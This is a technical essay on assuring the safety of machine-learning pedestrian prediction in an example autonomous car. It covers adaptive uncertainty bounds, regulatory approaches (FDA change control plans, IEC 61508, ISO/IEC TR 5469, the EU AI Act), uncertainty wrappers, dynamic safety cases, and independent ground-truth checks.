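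In the United States, a manufacturer applying to market a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it intends to make later. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress added this option to the law in December 2022, and the FDA explained how to use it for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024).

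A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and how far it may go. For a device that predicts a patient's blood sugar half an hour ahead, it might state that the width of the uncertainty interval can vary between 20 and 60 mg/dL. Each change has to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, so a plan to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The device also has to keep its intended use.

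The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the predictor if needed, evaluate its performance and release each update. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance, so it can't relax them after seeing a disappointing result. If the glucose predictor's intervals must contain at least 95% of true values in every age group, and a new version's intervals contain only 91% in children, the manufacturer cannot release that version under the plan.

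The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A wider glucose interval would warn of more dangerous lows, but it would also cause more false alarms, and patients might start to ignore the alarms. The manufacturer must explain how the tests in the protocol control these risks.

The FDA's guidance allows automatic changes on a single device. Under the guidance, manufacturers should state whether people or software will implement each change, and whether it will be the same on all devices or vary, for example to suit a hospital or patient. Retraining a model this way would be difficult, because the device itself would have to test each new version and reject any that failed. An interval width that stays within a tested range avoids this problem.

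An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications. This is a precedent for agreeing on changes in advance, but it does not show that the FDA would accept a safety bound that changes ten times a second.

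The iLet, an insulin pump system that the FDA cleared in May 2023, may be a closer parallel. Its dosing algorithm starts from the patient's body weight and then adapts to the patient, who does not have to adjust the usual pump settings. Two patients of the same weight can therefore receive different doses from the same software. This adaptation is part of the device's function, so the manufacturer does not need permission each time a dose changes. The developer of the example car could treat the changing radius the same way and use a change control plan only for changes to the update rule.

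The comparison has limits, because a patient with an insulin pump has agreed to use it and been trained to respond to its alarms, while the pedestrian has not agreed to the predictor's use and does not know how large her circle is.

### Factories and railways

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction and against dynamic reconfiguration, which means moving software to other hardware when a part fails. An adaptive radius is neither, and a developer may depart from the advice with a documented justification, so the standard doesn't clearly prohibit runtime adaptation. However, it offers little help in approving it.

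A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, deals with AI in safety functions more directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but other methods can establish the properties it needs.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

The car's update rule would probably belong in Class I because it is a few lines of arithmetic. The frozen network might belong in Class II. A network that retrains on the road would be in Class III unless the developer could check every version that retraining could produce.

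TR 5469 also describes supervision functions that keep an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. A minimum radius would be a simple supervision function. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC designed the TS 22440 series to add them, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to establish the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard. A robot arm that keeps clear of workers might still be allowed to adjust its clearance, but not to reduce it below what the risk assessment supports.

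Germany has a specification for uncertainty estimates themselves, DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning*. A DIN SPEC is voluntary, and interested organisations can produce one without the full consensus that a German standard needs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, a method for detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The citation does not make SafeML a requirement, and complying with the specification would not amount to approval.

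Railways have less to go on. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find that the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when developers may use it, how they should implement it or how anyone should certify it. European railway rules offer three ways to justify a risk, and Thomas and Conrad see difficulties with all of them:

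- **Following an accepted code of practice.** No universal code exists for safety-critical machine learning, in rail or in other industries.
- **Comparing the system with a similar one already in use.** Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so they are a poor comparison for a train on an open line. Human drivers are a possible reference, but one study found that even in good visibility they could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles.
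- **Estimating the risk explicitly.** This is possible, but published analyses of what a train's perception system must achieve disagree with one another.

One German project, safe.trAIn, chose a 1% probability that the perception system fails when it is needed. This figure applies to a whole encounter with an obstacle, while the example car's 1% target miss rate applies to a single prediction. If a pedestrian is in view for 10 seconds, the car makes 100 predictions. The chance of at least one miss would be 63% if misses were independent, but could be close to 1% if they always came in long runs. A developer who wanted to adopt the railway figure would have to define which misses during an encounter count as a failure.

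### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many sectors, and two of its provisions deal directly with change in use. One of them, Article 15(4), applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also mitigate any loops that remain.

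The example car could have such a loop. Suppose its circle grows, so it starts stopping earlier for people at the kerb. Regular pedestrians notice that it always gives way and start walking out without slowing down. The network learned from people who wait for cars, so it predicts that they will wait. Its errors grow, the circle grows further, and the car gives way even earlier. A maximum radius would limit the circle's growth, but the loop would remain. The developer would have to compare pedestrians' behaviour around cars with large and small circles to detect it.

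Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act does not divide the description into the same three parts.

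The Act, like the UN vehicle rules, leaves it unclear whether runtime adaptation counts as "learning". This may matter less for Article 43(4), because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. A radius that moves within a documented range should therefore not trigger a new assessment, whether or not the adaptation counts as learning.

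These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law.

Even after those dates, most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains. But when the European Commission writes new rules on AI safety components under the vehicle legislation, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15(4), so the article's safeguards on feedback could come to apply to cars. The Commission has no such duty for Article 43(4), which is in a different section. A carmaker therefore cannot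 rely on the Act for advance approval of an adaptive bound.

Aviation is an example of this indirect route. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the same section of the Act. Article 15(4) allows for high-risk systems that continue to learn, but the proposal excludes continuous learning, at least at first. The authorities responsible for cars could be just as strict.

### How the three approaches compare

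The approaches differ most in how they treat a network that retrains itself. The adaptive circle is a borderline case under every approach, so the table's entries on it are interpretations.

| Approach | Example | Frozen network with an adaptive circle | Network that retrains in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only frozen models | EASA's 2024 guidance, draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Possible if the update rule counts as conventional software | Excluded |
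| Approve a range of changes in advance | FDA change control plan, AI Act Article 43(4) | Possible if the documents define the range | Possible if every new version can be tested |
| Require safeguards on feedback | AI Act Article 15(4) | Safeguards required if adaptation counts as learning | Allowed with safeguards |

Freezing the model makes the assessor's work easiest, because the tested network is the one in service. However, a network that becomes unreliable stays unreliable until the manufacturer releases an update. Approving changes in advance allows faster correction, but only of problems the manufacturer foresaw. Safeguards on feedback do not limit how far a system may change, so on their own they would not prevent a circle from shrinking to 0.3 m.

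A developer can combine the three approaches by giving the example car a frozen network, a radius that stays within a range approved in advance, and checks for feedback loops. The advance approval would be the hardest part to write.

### What an advance approval for the car would specify

The update rule comes first. Suppose the approval specifies quantile tracking with a target miss rate of 1%, a step size of 0.05 m and a radius between 1.2 m and 2.5 m. These values determine how fast the circle can change. If every prediction starts to miss, the circle needs 27 scored misses to grow from its minimum to its maximum radius. This takes 4.6 seconds, including the 2 seconds before the first score arrives. Shrinking back to the minimum takes 2,600 hits, or more than four minutes.

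Those times assume a single pedestrian. If ten people are in view and share one radius, the car receives 100 scores a second instead of 10. The radius could then jump from the minimum to the maximum within 0.3 seconds of the first scores, and fall back in 26 seconds. Giving each pedestrian a separate radius would avoid this, but many are in view for only a few seconds, so their radii would hardly have time to adapt. The approval has to state which version the car uses, because the two behave very differently even with the same formula and constants.

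It should also state what happens when a score is missing. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van, the car could leave the radius unchanged. The car should not count the missing score as a hit, because the circle would then shrink just when the car's view is most limited.

As under the UN rules, the developer needs evidence that the car is safe at both ends of the permitted range. The minimum of 1.2 m came from the recorded errors of one network. If the manufacturer replaces that network, those errors no longer justify the minimum, even if the update rule stays the same, so the approval should apply only to the network named in it.

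A fixed rule also allows a simple check on the software. With a single pedestrian in view, the radius must grow by 49.5 mm after a miss and shrink by 0.5 mm after a hit, unless it has reached a limit or no score arrived. A memory error that changed the radius from 2.4 m to 1.3 m would fail this check, even though 1.3 m is within the permitted range. The car could then switch to the maximum radius and begin its fallback.

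Conditions for stopping are harder to set. Once the circle reaches its maximum of 2.5 m, the rule cannot enlarge it further, and the long-run guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the approval requires the car to slow to a halt after five misses with the circle at its maximum. If errors suddenly rise to 3 m, the circle takes 4.6 seconds to reach its maximum, and the car must wait another 2 seconds to score the first prediction made at that size. The fifth miss comes about 7 seconds after the errors rise. By then, a car travelling at 30 km/h that had not already braked would have covered almost 60 m.

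If misses counted at any radius, five in a row would trigger the halt much sooner, after 2.4 seconds. But the car would then stop in every street market before the circle could adapt. The developer has to choose between a condition that leaves no time for adaptation and one that reacts late.

A monitor that examines the inputs can work before the pedestrian's true position is known. In a simulated convoy of automated vehicles, Arshadizadeh and colleagues used SafeML to check camera images of traffic signs. SafeML measures how far an image's colours are from those in the training data, then estimates how often a difference that large would occur by chance. If the probability is 1% or less in any of the three colour channels, the system treats the sign recognition as unreliable and can switch to a simpler driving mode.

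With that threshold, between 1% and 3% of the example car's images would fail the test even if nothing had changed, depending on how closely the colour channels agree. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 3 to 10 seconds. To reduce false alarms, the developer would need to set a stricter threshold or require several alarms in a row, and both make detection slower. Unusual images are also an imperfect warning, since a pedestrian can behave unpredictably in ordinary light.

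Finally, the approval must state how the car may restart after a halt. If the car always resets the radius to 1.2 m, it could drive back into the same crowd with its smallest circle. It could instead restart with the 2.5 m circle and let hits reduce it, or wait until a person has reviewed the recorded errors. Waiting for a review is safer for nearby pedestrians, but a stationary car in a busy street creates other risks.

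## What does runtime adaptation contribute to a safety case?

Runtime adaptation can support a claim about how often the predicted circles miss pedestrians in the long run, and developers can use its records to detect that the original calibration no longer fits the streets where the car drives. It cannot establish that the next circle will contain the pedestrian or that the car is safe. Those claims need other evidence, such as uncertainty estimates based on current conditions, tests of the whole vehicle, and a way to revise confidence in the safety case after release.

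### From a working update rule to a safe car

A developer might use an adaptive bound to support four claims:

1. The update rule works as designed.
2. Past predictions met the coverage target.
3. The circle will contain the pedestrian in the next prediction.
4. The car is safe.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. Code review and tests can establish the first, for instance by confirming that the radius grows by 49.5 mm after each miss. But the rule counts only the misses that the car observes. Suppose the car can score 90% of its predictions, and 1% of those miss. In the other 10%, the pedestrian disappears behind a van or round a corner. If 20% of those predictions miss, the true miss rate is 2.9%, even though the rule worked as designed. To support the second claim, the developer could film some streets from above and score the predictions that the car could not. Without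 such footage, the only safe assumption is that every unscored prediction missed, which gives a miss rate of 10.9%.

A good record does not establish the third claim either, because the long-run guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. In the street-market cycle, only 1% of predictions missed overall, but after one miss the next prediction also missed 95% of the time. The developer therefore needs separate evidence for each foreseeable situation, and evidence that the car recognises the situation before it draws the circle. Even then, the developer can claim only that the circle will contain the pedestrian with at least 99% probability in that kind of situation.

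Whether a correct circle keeps the car safe depends on the rest of the vehicle. The planner might find no path, or the brakes might be too weak on a wet road. A pedestrian whom the cameras never detect gets no circle, so she cannot count as a miss. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, describe a similar gap for a pilotless aircraft on the ground, where a neural network estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. They distinguish between how accurate that estimate is, whether the aircraft stays close enough to the centreline, and whether it leaves the runway. They argue that safety is largely a property of the whole system.

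Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start with a systematic search for system hazards. They use fault trees to trace each hazard back to combinations of component failures, and from these work out how often the learned component can be allowed to fail. They estimate its actual failure rate from how often each kind of input occurs in use.

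For the example car, suppose the circle misses in 1% of encounters, the pedestrian is in the car's path in 2% of those misses, and the car fails to stop in 5% of those. That gives one collision in 100,000 encounters, or one every 1,000 hours at 100 encounters an hour, which is already far too many. The 2% may also be too low, because it is based on misses being no more dangerous than other moments, and people often cause misses by stepping into the road. If half of all misses involve somebody in the car's path, there is one collision every 40 hours.

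### A wider circle as evidence against the case

The developer justified the radius of 1.2 m by showing that only about 1% of errors exceeded it. If the circle later settles at 1.6 m, more than 1% of errors on these streets must exceed 1.2 m. The original evidence then no longer supports the claim, even if the car's coverage is still 99%. The developer also has to re-examine the starting and minimum radii, because the same calibration may have justified them.

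An increase in the radius does not always indicate a problem. Growing from 1.2 m to 1.6 m takes at least nine misses, but one person who suddenly turns can cause all nine in less than a second. Nine misses with nine different people on different days would be much stronger evidence of a problem. To distinguish these cases, the car can separately count the encounters in which an error exceeded the approved 1.2 m, whatever the current radius.

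Suppose a month of driving produces 2,000 independent encounters, and the error exceeds 1.2 m in 45 of them instead of the expected 20. The 999 calibration errors were a random sample, so the true share of errors above 1.2 m might always have been somewhat more than 1%. Even allowing for that, 45 or more such errors would occur less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

A shrinking circle is weaker evidence in the developer's favour. It may mean only that the car has spent the week in a quiet suburb, and it provides no information about the next market. Runtime adaptation is therefore most useful as temporary protection, because the car drives with a larger circle while engineers find out why the calibration no longer fits.

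### Estimating uncertainty outside the model

An adaptive bound reacts only after misses, but rain or darkness can signal larger errors before the first miss. Kläs and Sembach proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019 to use such information. A wrapper is software around a trained model that estimates how likely the model's output is to be wrong, without changing the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that a wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty. Some errors remain even under good conditions, and testing measures these. Others come from poor input, such as a dark image. The rest arise when somebody uses the model outside the conditions it was built for.

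To account for input quality, the wrapper can use a decision tree that groups inputs by factors such as rain and light. Suppose the developer records 5 misses in 1,000 encounters in dry daylight and 2 misses in 100 encounters in rain at dusk. The observed miss rates are 0.5% and 2%, but the upper limits on the true rates, at 95% confidence, are about 1% and 6%. The wrapper reports these upper limits rather than the observed rates, so a group with little data gets a cautious estimate. If there is also a 1% chance that the car is outside its operational design domain (ODD), and the developer counts every prediction made there as wrong, the limit for rain at dusk rises from 6% to about 7%.

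*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names wrappers and conformal prediction as two external methods that can give statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction takes a permitted miss rate and calculates a radius, whereas a wrapper takes a fixed statement, such as "she will be within 1.2 m of this point", and estimates the chance that it is false.

A wrapper's estimate can change as soon as it starts to rain, without waiting 2 seconds for the actual outcome. However, the wrapper accounts only for factors the developer included. A street market on a sunny afternoon would look like ideal conditions unless the number of people in view was one of those factors. A decision tree also has hard boundaries, so slightly heavier rain could make the estimate jump from 1% to 6%.

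The estimates themselves need testing. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). It splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

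Variance depends only on how often the model is wrong. Resolution measures how well the uncertainty estimates separate risky situations from safe ones, and unreliability measures how far the estimates are from the observed error rates. If 1% of predictions were wrong overall, a wrapper that always estimated a 1% chance of error would have perfect reliability, but its resolution would be zero and it would never flag a risky situation. For safety, the most important part of unreliability is overconfidence, which comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

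### Combining tests with evidence from operation

A safety case often rests its failure rate on test results alone. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine test results with evidence about how the car is used. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the network overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a probability below 0.2%, shown with 99.99% confidence. They limit the probability of a dangerous failure to

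t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

Here t is the upper limit that tests place on the failure rate, o is the probability that the car uses the network outside its intended scope, d is the share of failures that a monitor catches in time, and g is the share of out-of-scope uses that the car detects. The formula counts every undetected out-of-scope use as a failure, because nobody can test all such uses representatively. Strictly, the first term should be t(1 − o)(1 − d), but with these numbers the difference is negligible.

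Each row of the table adds one kind of evidence and shows the highest value of t that still meets the target. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels and that each wrong label hides a failure.

| Evidence included | Highest permitted t | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope, 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor that caught 85 of 200 failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
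| GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With 100,000 test images, the target in the first row allows at most 148 overlooked signs. Wrong labels reduce that limit to 63, so a few labelling errors matter as much as a large improvement in the network. The monitor caught 42.5% of the failures, but with only 200 examples, Kläs and colleagues can claim a detection rate of no more than 30% at their confidence level. The GPS check is worth including because half of the out-of-scope uses occur when the car leaves Germany, and the check detects 99% of those.

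They do not recommend putting a number on more general detectors of unfamiliar input, such as SafeML. A developer can measure a detector's false alarms, but cannot collect a representative sample of everything the car was not designed for. They would still install such a detector as a last line of defence.

The probability of leaving the scope rests partly on expert judgement, and it rises over time as road signs, vehicles and buildings change. If tests support a t of 0.15%, the argument fails once the out-of-scope probability exceeds 0.05%, unless a monitor compensates for it. The safety case is therefore valid only for a limited time. The limits on t, o and d also may not all hold at the same time. If each has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, confidence that all three hold could be as low as 99.97%.

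Runtime adaptation can help the pedestrian predictor's safety case through d or t in the formula. The monitor's share d includes only failures that the car flags in time to act. The car recognises a miss 2 seconds after the prediction, which is too late, so the update rule adds nothing to d for that pedestrian. A wrapper that flags rain at dusk could contribute to d because it warns when the car makes the prediction. The update rule can lower t, provided the developer tests the car with the rule running and in realistic sequences of streets.

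Adaptation also does little to reduce o, the share of time the car spends outside its ODD. If the target is a 1% miss rate and the car spends 0.5% of its time outside its ODD, tests must show a miss rate of no more than about 0.5%. By the rule of three, this takes about 600 independent encounters without a miss instead of 300. If the car spends 1% of its time outside, no test result can show that it meets the target.

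### Acting on an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate improves safety only if the car acts on it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways to do this in a simulation of two vehicles driving in convoy at 60 to 80 km/h. The following vehicle's safe distance depends on how hard the leader can brake, which depends on the road's grip. Without an estimate of the grip, the software has to assume the highest possible value. A learned component can estimate the grip, but if its estimate is too low, the following vehicle drives too close.

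| Method | What the software uses | Average safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Always the highest possible grip | 14.7 m |
| Static uncertainty | An estimate with an uncertainty fixed at design time | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | The estimate if its uncertainty is acceptable, otherwise the worst case | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation | 12.3 m |
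| Safety margin selector | A grip value high enough that the chance of its being too low is acceptable | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation | 10.4 m |

The best method shortens the distance by 29% when the reaction time is 0.1 seconds. When the reaction time is 0.8 seconds, the reduction is only 13%, from 33.4 m to 29.0 m, because the vehicle needs most of that distance for the reaction time.

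These figures show how much a good uncertainty estimate could shorten the distances, but not that the shorter distances are safe. The simulation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, cut off at physical limits, and that the software has the exact curve. The permitted chance of an error is one in 100,000 when a driver supervises and one in a million otherwise. At such low probabilities, a wrong assumption about large errors would greatly change the result, as it did for the pedestrian's circle. In some settings with an imprecise grip estimate, the methods gave no advantage over assuming the worst case.

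The example car's software works like a safety margin selector, choosing a circle radius that keeps the chance of a miss acceptable. An uncertainty supervisor would instead use the 1.2 m circle while a wrapper estimated that it was reliable, and otherwise switch to the 10 m circle, which a running pedestrian cannot leave in 2 seconds. Having only two radii makes this easier to test, but the car would often jump from driving normally to braking hard.

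In these patterns, "adaptive" means that the permitted uncertainty depends on the situation, such as the speed or whether a driver is supervising, not that the software updates a bound from its errors. A developer might accept more misses at walking pace, because a collision would do less harm. Groß and colleagues note that ISO 26262 prohibits developers from dividing driving into such narrow situations that the required integrity level falls inappropriately.

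A limit on the chance of error per decision does not specify how errors at successive moments depend on one another. At ten decisions a second, a permitted chance of one in a million per decision gives a 3.5% chance of at least one error per hour if errors are independent. If errors come in long runs, they begin much less often but last longer. The safety case needs to specify which pattern it assumes.

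### Updating confidence in the argument

A wider uncertainty circle changes how the car drives within a tenth of a second. In a dynamic safety case, an idea Denney, Pai and Habli introduced in 2015, engineers by contrast update their confidence in a claim as operating data arrive. If their confidence falls, they might exclude certain streets from the ODD or retrain the network.

Confidence in the network should depend on prediction errors above the approved 1.2 m rather than on the car's coverage, which recovers once the uncertainty circle has grown, even if the predictions are no better.

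Herd and Heinemann express confidence with subjective logic, which divides it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, the three values are

r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. For example, a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty because the test data may be flawed.

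During driving, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations slowly raise belief in the claim. Violations also bring an immediate penalty that moves belief to disbelief. If the penalty is proportional, one violation in ten frames moves a twelfth of the belief, cutting it from 95.6% to 87.6%. An ordinary statistical update would hardly change the belief, because one failure has little weight against 2,440 earlier observations. After the penalty, with the original test data, restoring the belief would take more than seven minutes of driving without a violation at ten frames a second.

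In simulated drives, belief in the claim fell after violations and recovered slowly, as intended, and a short drive at night left more uncertainty than the longer ones. But the monitor is lenient, because it counts a frame in favour of the claim even when the network misses four of ten cones. A frame with no cones also counts in favour, so an empty road raises confidence. The simulator also supplied the true positions of the cones, which a real car would not have. The method treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they often show the same cones.

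A single confidence value for a whole component can hide a weakness in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record for each. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. It then combines the records into one overall value, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

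Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 decisions in eight situations with known failure rates, and the method's estimates approached the true rates. They then tested it on a network that detects people in BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The network found 65% of the people overall. It did equally well in clear daylight but found only 58% on rainy nights and 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Combining the results from each situation still gave 65% overall, but with 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the data in a single record, because some situations had very little data.

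The fog result is already strong evidence that the network's true detection rate in fog is below 65%, though they treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. If detections were independent, a network with a 65% detection rate would find so few of 22 people in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. The evidence is weaker if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image.

The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. An adaptive circle does not meet this assumption, because its miss rate in the rain depends on how large the circle was when the rain began. The method also never discounts old observations. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 10% after 100,000 observations, the estimate rises only to 1.09% after another 1,000. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest discounting old data in future work. They also note that dozens of conditions would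 create far more situations than anyone could collect data for.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates confidence from conditions instead of observed failures. Its example is a self-parking car. The paper traces the ways the car could hit a pedestrian, then turns the resulting fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The variables include fog, lighting, speed, the completeness of the training data and the uncertainty of the object detector. When sensors report fog, the network recalculates the probability that the detector is working safely.

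The software can lower its confidence value before anything goes wrong. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the software in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it displayed the confidence value as the weather changed during a drive. They do not report whether low values coincided with missed pedestrians, so the demonstration shows that the calculation runs but not that it is correct.

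One of the inputs is also questionable because it measures a dataset's completeness by the share of its images that show relevant scenes. A dataset with 5,000 relevant images among 100,000 scores 5%, while one with 50 among 100 scores 50%, although the first has a hundred times as many relevant images.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

A confidence of 96% in a claim reflects only the doubts that somebody has quantified, so it may differ from the probability that the claim is true. If the example car records 10,000 predictions without a miss, the formula for subjective logic gives an uncertainty of 0.02%. Successive errors are strongly correlated, so the predictions may provide only as much evidence as about 100 independent ones, and the uncertainty should then be about 2%. Neither figure includes the possibility that the tracker confuses two pedestrians and scores the wrong one.

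Simon Burton, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in an abstract published by SCSC, Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, that AI operating in an open world challenges the basic assumptions of established safety engineering. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods, which they expect to reduce but not close the gaps in assurance.

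One response is to describe confidence in words instead of assigning it a probability. Rueß and Burton describe eliminative induction, in which engineers gain confidence by listing reasons to doubt a claim and resolving them one at a time. They might record that they have resolved seven of ten doubts, without converting this into a 70% chance that the claim is true. The three remaining doubts stay on record, including any that nobody can measure. However, the count does not show which doubts matter most, and it omits doubts that nobody has thought of.

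Supporters of quantifying doubts reply that leaving a doubt out of the calculation treats it as zero. Kläs and colleagues make this argument, and when they included wrong labels in their calculation, the permitted number of overlooked stop signs fell from 148 to 63. Merely stating in the safety case that labels are imperfect would not have revealed the size of this effect. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) likewise considers statistical arguments about remaining failures necessary, because machine learning is statistical. But it finds that researchers have produced many separate metrics without showing that together they demonstrate acceptable safety.

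Subjective logic addresses part of the objection by keeping uncertainty separate from disbelief. But by default this uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it shrinks as they accumulate, even if they all come from one street. Herd and Heinemann can add uncertainty by hand when the data are poor, but they then choose the amount by judgement, even though it looks like a measurement.

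The two approaches can also be combined. Kläs and colleagues pair their calculation with an argument that the developer has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, so meeting the numerical target is not enough by itself. Herd and colleagues consider complete statistical evidence for a whole vehicle infeasible, and expect safety cases to combine figures for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

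The objection is much stronger against using a confidence score to approve a car than against using it as an alarm. If the score falls because pedestrians keep ending up more than 1.2 m from their predicted positions, engineers have a reason to act, even if the score omits other doubts. If it rises after a month without incident, the unquantified doubts are as serious as before. A developer could therefore let a low score restrict the car automatically, but require a person to review the unresolved doubts before lifting the restriction.

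## What must an assessor still verify?

An assessor has to check the whole loop through which the car corrects itself. The car observes where a pedestrian went, calculates the error score, adjusts the radius and plans around the new circle. Its driving then affects what the next pedestrian does. A fault at any of these steps can leave the circle too small while the car's records still show 99% coverage. Suppose the example car uses the rule from the advance approval, which is quantile tracking with a target miss rate of 1%, a step size of 0.05 m and a radius between 1.2 m and 2.5 m.

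### Whether the observed position is true

The car scores its predictions against positions measured by its own sensors. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that a perception system in operation has no access to the ground truth, such as whether an object really exists. If the cameras never detect a pedestrian, the car computes no error score for her, and the update rule does not adjust for the missed detection.

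A shared sensor fault is harder to notice because the scores keep arriving. Suppose a knock turns a camera by 3 degrees while the car is parked. A pedestrian 20 m away then appears about 1 m to one side of her true position. While the car waits at a junction, its prediction of her position and its observation 2 seconds later are both wrong by the same distance in the same direction, so the error score doesn't change. The circle stays at 1.2 m, but its centre is about 1 m from where it should be.

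In March 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise hit an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still expected it to keep moving, based on the anticipated behaviour of the hidden front section, so the car braked too late. The document does not describe any scoring of predictions, but if a predictor's errors had been measured against the software's own estimate of the hidden section, they would have looked small until the collision.

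The assessor therefore needs a source of truth that does not share the car's faults. Burton and McDermid (2023) similarly argue in *Closing the gaps* that when a system manages itself, the supervising part needs a fundamentally different model from the part it supervises, or it can't detect what that part has missed. For the example car, this source could be a camera above the street, or people who label the raw sensor recordings.

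Labelling every recording would take too long, and engineers who choose which ones to label may favour those made in clear daylight. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* offers a method that selects moments at random. Over T rounds, it requests the true answer in a fraction of about T^(−1/3) of them, and it gets no feedback on the bounds it issues. For an hour of the car's predictions, that would be about 3%, or 1,090 moments. In the paper, each request replaces a prediction. A moving car can't skip predictions, but it could save its raw data at random moments for later labelling. Each labelled moment shows whether a bound of any given radius would have contained the pedestrian, so the same sample can test both 1.2 m and 2.5 m.

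Labelers must mark every pedestrian in the scene, including those the car did not detect. If the miss rate in the labeled sample is clearly higher than in the car's own records for the same period, the coverage claim fails, however well the update rule works.

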